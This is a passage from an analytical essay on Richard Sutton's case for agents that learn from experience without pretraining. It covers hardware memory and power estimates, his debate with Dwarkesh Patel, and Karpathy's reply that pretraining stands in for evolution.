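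The power target is hard to meet mainly because of memory. Learning from one moment of experience takes about six operations per parameter, so updating a trillion parameters ten times a second would need 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, only 6 per cent of what one H100 can do. But storing those parameters at 16 bits each takes two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The agent would need 25 of these chips just for storage, and at 700 watts each they could draw 17,500 watts, almost 900 times the target. Oak Lab would need very different hardware, or an agent that uses only a small part of its network at any moment.

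### Whether to start with what people know

Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they learn what a person would say but never learn what would happen in response. He told Patel that intelligence requires a goal, and predicting the next word isn't one because it changes nothing outside the model. He argues that without a goal there is no right answer to learn, so he doesn't accept that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge.

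Patel replied that models trained by reinforcement learning do have goals, such as solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He thereby concedes that human text can be a useful starting point in at least one field. Pretraining on such text gave the models Patel mentioned the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needed.

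They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton sees infants waving their arms and moving their eyes with nobody to copy, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited Henrich's work on culture and gave the example of Arctic seal hunting, which nobody could work out alone. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error.

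He is probably right about the first months of life, but he understates what copying adds later. In Herrmann's tests, two-year-olds copied demonstrated solutions far more readily than chimpanzees did. Squirrels don't learn from scratch either, because they inherit the results of a very long evolutionary search.

Sutton's best practical argument is that machines would have to learn from scratch only once. Every child has to start again, but developers could copy a trained agent and let the next one continue learning from there. This weakens Marcus's complaint about repeating what evolution has already done. But somebody would still have to pay for the first agent, and the savings come only if it succeeds.

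Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to the interview in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. In a passage that MarketNews reposted, he writes that "pretraining is our crappy evolution". He argues that nobody is going to rerun evolution, but developers can use the many documents on the internet to give billions of parameters a reasonable starting point before reinforcement learning begins. He still thinks the Bitter Lesson is correct, but sees it more as an ideal to pursue than as something developers will necessarily reach. Willison quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" that imitate people, though they could make these more like animals over time.

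Patel objected that evolution gave animals a way of learning, while pretraining gives a model knowledge. As Zvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy agreed that DNA contains miraculously compressed learning algorithms, but said he wanted to build something useful rather than an animal.

The difference in size between genomes and models supports Patel's distinction. The genome holds at most about a gigabyte, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and stores a good deal of knowledge about law and chemistry. Pretraining therefore substitutes for culture as well as evolution. This strengthens Karpathy's practical case, because a project without human text would have to replace both.

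In a later essay, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, and that a model of people can help an agent learn an accurate model of the world. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to achieve much more. Two of them, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that even if algorithms stopped improving, companies could automate most office work within about five years by collecting data on each kind of job. That would change the economy enormously, but Sutton's objection would still apply, because a system that needs new data from people for every job isn't learning the job for itself.

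Sutton proposes that agents should keep learning while they work, and Patel agrees that they will need to. Sutton also proposes that they should begin without human knowledge, but neither proposal depends on the other. A model pretrained on human text could in principle keep learning for years, while AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, stopped learning when its training ended.
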